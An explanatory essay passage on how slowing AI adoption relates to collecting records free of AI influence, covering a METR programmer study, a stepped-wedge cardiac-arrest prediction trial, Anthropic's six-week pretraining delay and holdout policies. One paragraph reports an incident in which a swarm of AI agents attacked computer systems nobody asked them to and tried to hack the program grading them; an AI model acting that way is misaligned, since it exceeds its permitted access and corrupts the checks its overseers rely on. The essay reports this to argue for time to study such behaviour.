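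Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also been in METR's previous study, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those AI helps most, but it calls its data very weak evidence. It is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that participants cannot choose.

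### Letting chance decide who waits

A health service that intends to introduce AI gradually can get much better records by randomising the order in which hospitals start, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. The hospitals still waiting are a fair comparison group because they were assigned to start later at random. While the trial lasts, the policy both slows adoption and supplies independent records.

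*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial at four Korean teaching hospitals. The system, DeepCARS, uses heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature to estimate a patient's risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The trial began in April 2025 and ran for a year, in five periods of about ten weeks. No hospital used DeepCARS in the first period, and one more started using it in each later period. Of the 20 combinations of hospital and period, 10 were without DeepCARS, the same share as in steady adoption. Staff without DeepCARS still had conventional warning scores, so their records are independent of DeepCARS but not of every earlier score.

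By March 2026 all four hospitals had switched, leaving no comparison group. Kim and colleagues expect the main results in 2027. If DeepCARS needs retraining in 2030, all the records from this trial will be at least four years old.

Even during the Korean trial, the unassisted records are on average nearly five months older than the assisted ones. *Reflection on modern methods* points out that a stepped-wedge trial builds in such a difference, whereas *cluster-randomised trials* normally avoid it. Seven of the ten unassisted hospital periods ended before September, and seven of the ten assisted ones began in November or later. If cardiac arrests are more common in winter, a simple before-and-after comparison would make DeepCARS look worse than it is. Comparing hospitals within the same period avoids this, but it cannot use the first period, when all four hospitals were unassisted, or the last,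 when all four were assisted.

The order also has to be random. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) discusses a planned trial whose investigators had decided not to randomise hospital wards, partly for ethical reasons. If managers choose the order, the keenest or best-staffed wards may go first, and the wards left waiting will have the same faults as late adopters.

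Staged introduction can be easier to accept than a permanent holdout, because everyone gets the system in the end. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* gives this as one reason for the design of a nationwide Brazilian trial, in which whole cities switch to AI-assisted X-ray reading in stages. A service that needs comparison cases after the last stage has to keep a small random share of cases without AI, which may be harder to accept.

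### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic recently delayed training a model for reasons unrelated to collecting data. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The delay is meant to improve the security of the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it, and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

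The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop further ones. That rule would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

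Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can shrink a company's lead without much effect on when anyone reaches a dangerous capability. It is also hard for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its computers for later stages of training anyway.

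Delaying pretraining by six weeks creates no independent records, whatever it achieves for safety. Anthropic's current models remain available during the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so people will keep writing web pages with Claude, accepting its suggestions and acting on its advice. Someone would still have to collect independent records. Twenty-five experts working 40 hours a week could complete the 6,000 hours budgeted earlier for 10,000 scans in six weeks, but they could do so just as well without a delay.

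Some ways of slowing AI would even increase the amount of circular data. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, this research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. Customers could meanwhile use existing models much more, and those models would influence more of the records that later models learn from.

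### What slowing can do that better data cannot

Independent records do little against some of the most serious dangers. They won't stop a thief from copying a model or a criminal from using one to attack a hospital's computers. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that graded them. He fears that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. A holdout set in radiology would not reduce that risk, but a slower pace would give researchers time to study such behaviour before agents become more capable.

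Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Extra time would also let the public debate how society should use AI. The AI Futures Project wants far more time and proposes delaying superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

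Slowing deployment can also help with the data problem if people use the time well. A baseline, a measurement of how people perform before they have AI, is much easier to record early, and the chance to record one can pass quickly. METR ran its first study from February to June 2025. In its second, which began in August, it already had trouble finding programmers willing to do half their tasks without AI. A hospital that postponed a new AI system by three months could have all its doctors read a standard set of scans in that time.

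Slower adoption also leaves more ordinary work for trainees, which a small holdout set can't do. If 1,000 doctors share 10,000 unassisted cases a year, each doctor gets ten, far too few to learn from, so a service that adopts AI quickly would need protected practice as well. Setting up the institutions also takes time. A data trustee needs staff and a legal basis, and a health service needs ethical approval and public support before it withholds a useful score from anyone.

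### Is a data requirement a slowdown in disguise?

A company might suspect that people who failed to get a pause will demand independent data instead, and that this would have much the same effect as a pause. Whether the suspicion is correct depends on how much AI use a rule requiring such data would prevent, and for how long.

Exempting a random 1% of patients from AI assistance reduces the number of assisted cases by as much as switching the AI off for everyone for less than four days a year. The other 99% get the system as soon as it is ready. A ban on AI assistance in diagnosis would withhold it from every patient and produce far more independent records than are needed to measure the system's accuracy.

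Some arrangements fall between a small holdout and a ban. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* describes a trial that randomly assigned weekdays to routine care or to AI triage, in which software moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. The trial exempts many more patients from AI triage than a 1% holdout would, but only until it ends. English Wikipedia's guideline against AI-written text is closer to a ban because it covers every article, though editors can still use AI elsewhere.

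Rules that make independent data a condition of release would slow deployment. QRISK3, for example, estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. If a regulator approved a new version only after its developers had tested it on ten years of outcomes from patients without a score, other patients would also wait ten years for it. The regulator could avoid this delay by approving the new version on the available evidence and requiring developers to track a holdout set of patients without a score while it is in use.

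A larger holdout slows deployment more. In the earlier illustration, a small hospital needed a 10% holdout, which is like switching the system off for more than five weeks a year. This is another reason for small hospitals to share a holdout. A legal upper limit on the exempt share would stop a later government from raising it step by step until the exemption worked as a ban.

Even a small exemption may burden the people who have to work without AI. One programmer in a METR study avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. But that study withheld AI from about half of the tasks. If only 1% of tasks were exempt, a programmer would do one task in 100 without AI, and would have much less reason to drop out or hold back difficult tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether people accept exemptions that small.

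Everson and colleagues' survey offers some indirect evidence on whether checking AI holds back its use. After adjustment for other characteristics, hospitals that used one of the three methods of evaluating their predictive AI were 23 percentage points more likely than those that used none to have generative AI or plan to have it within a year. But only 40% of hospitals that used all three methods already had generative AI, compared with 61% of those that used one. Thorough checking may therefore delay adoption somewhat without preventing it, though a survey taken at one time can't show which caused which.
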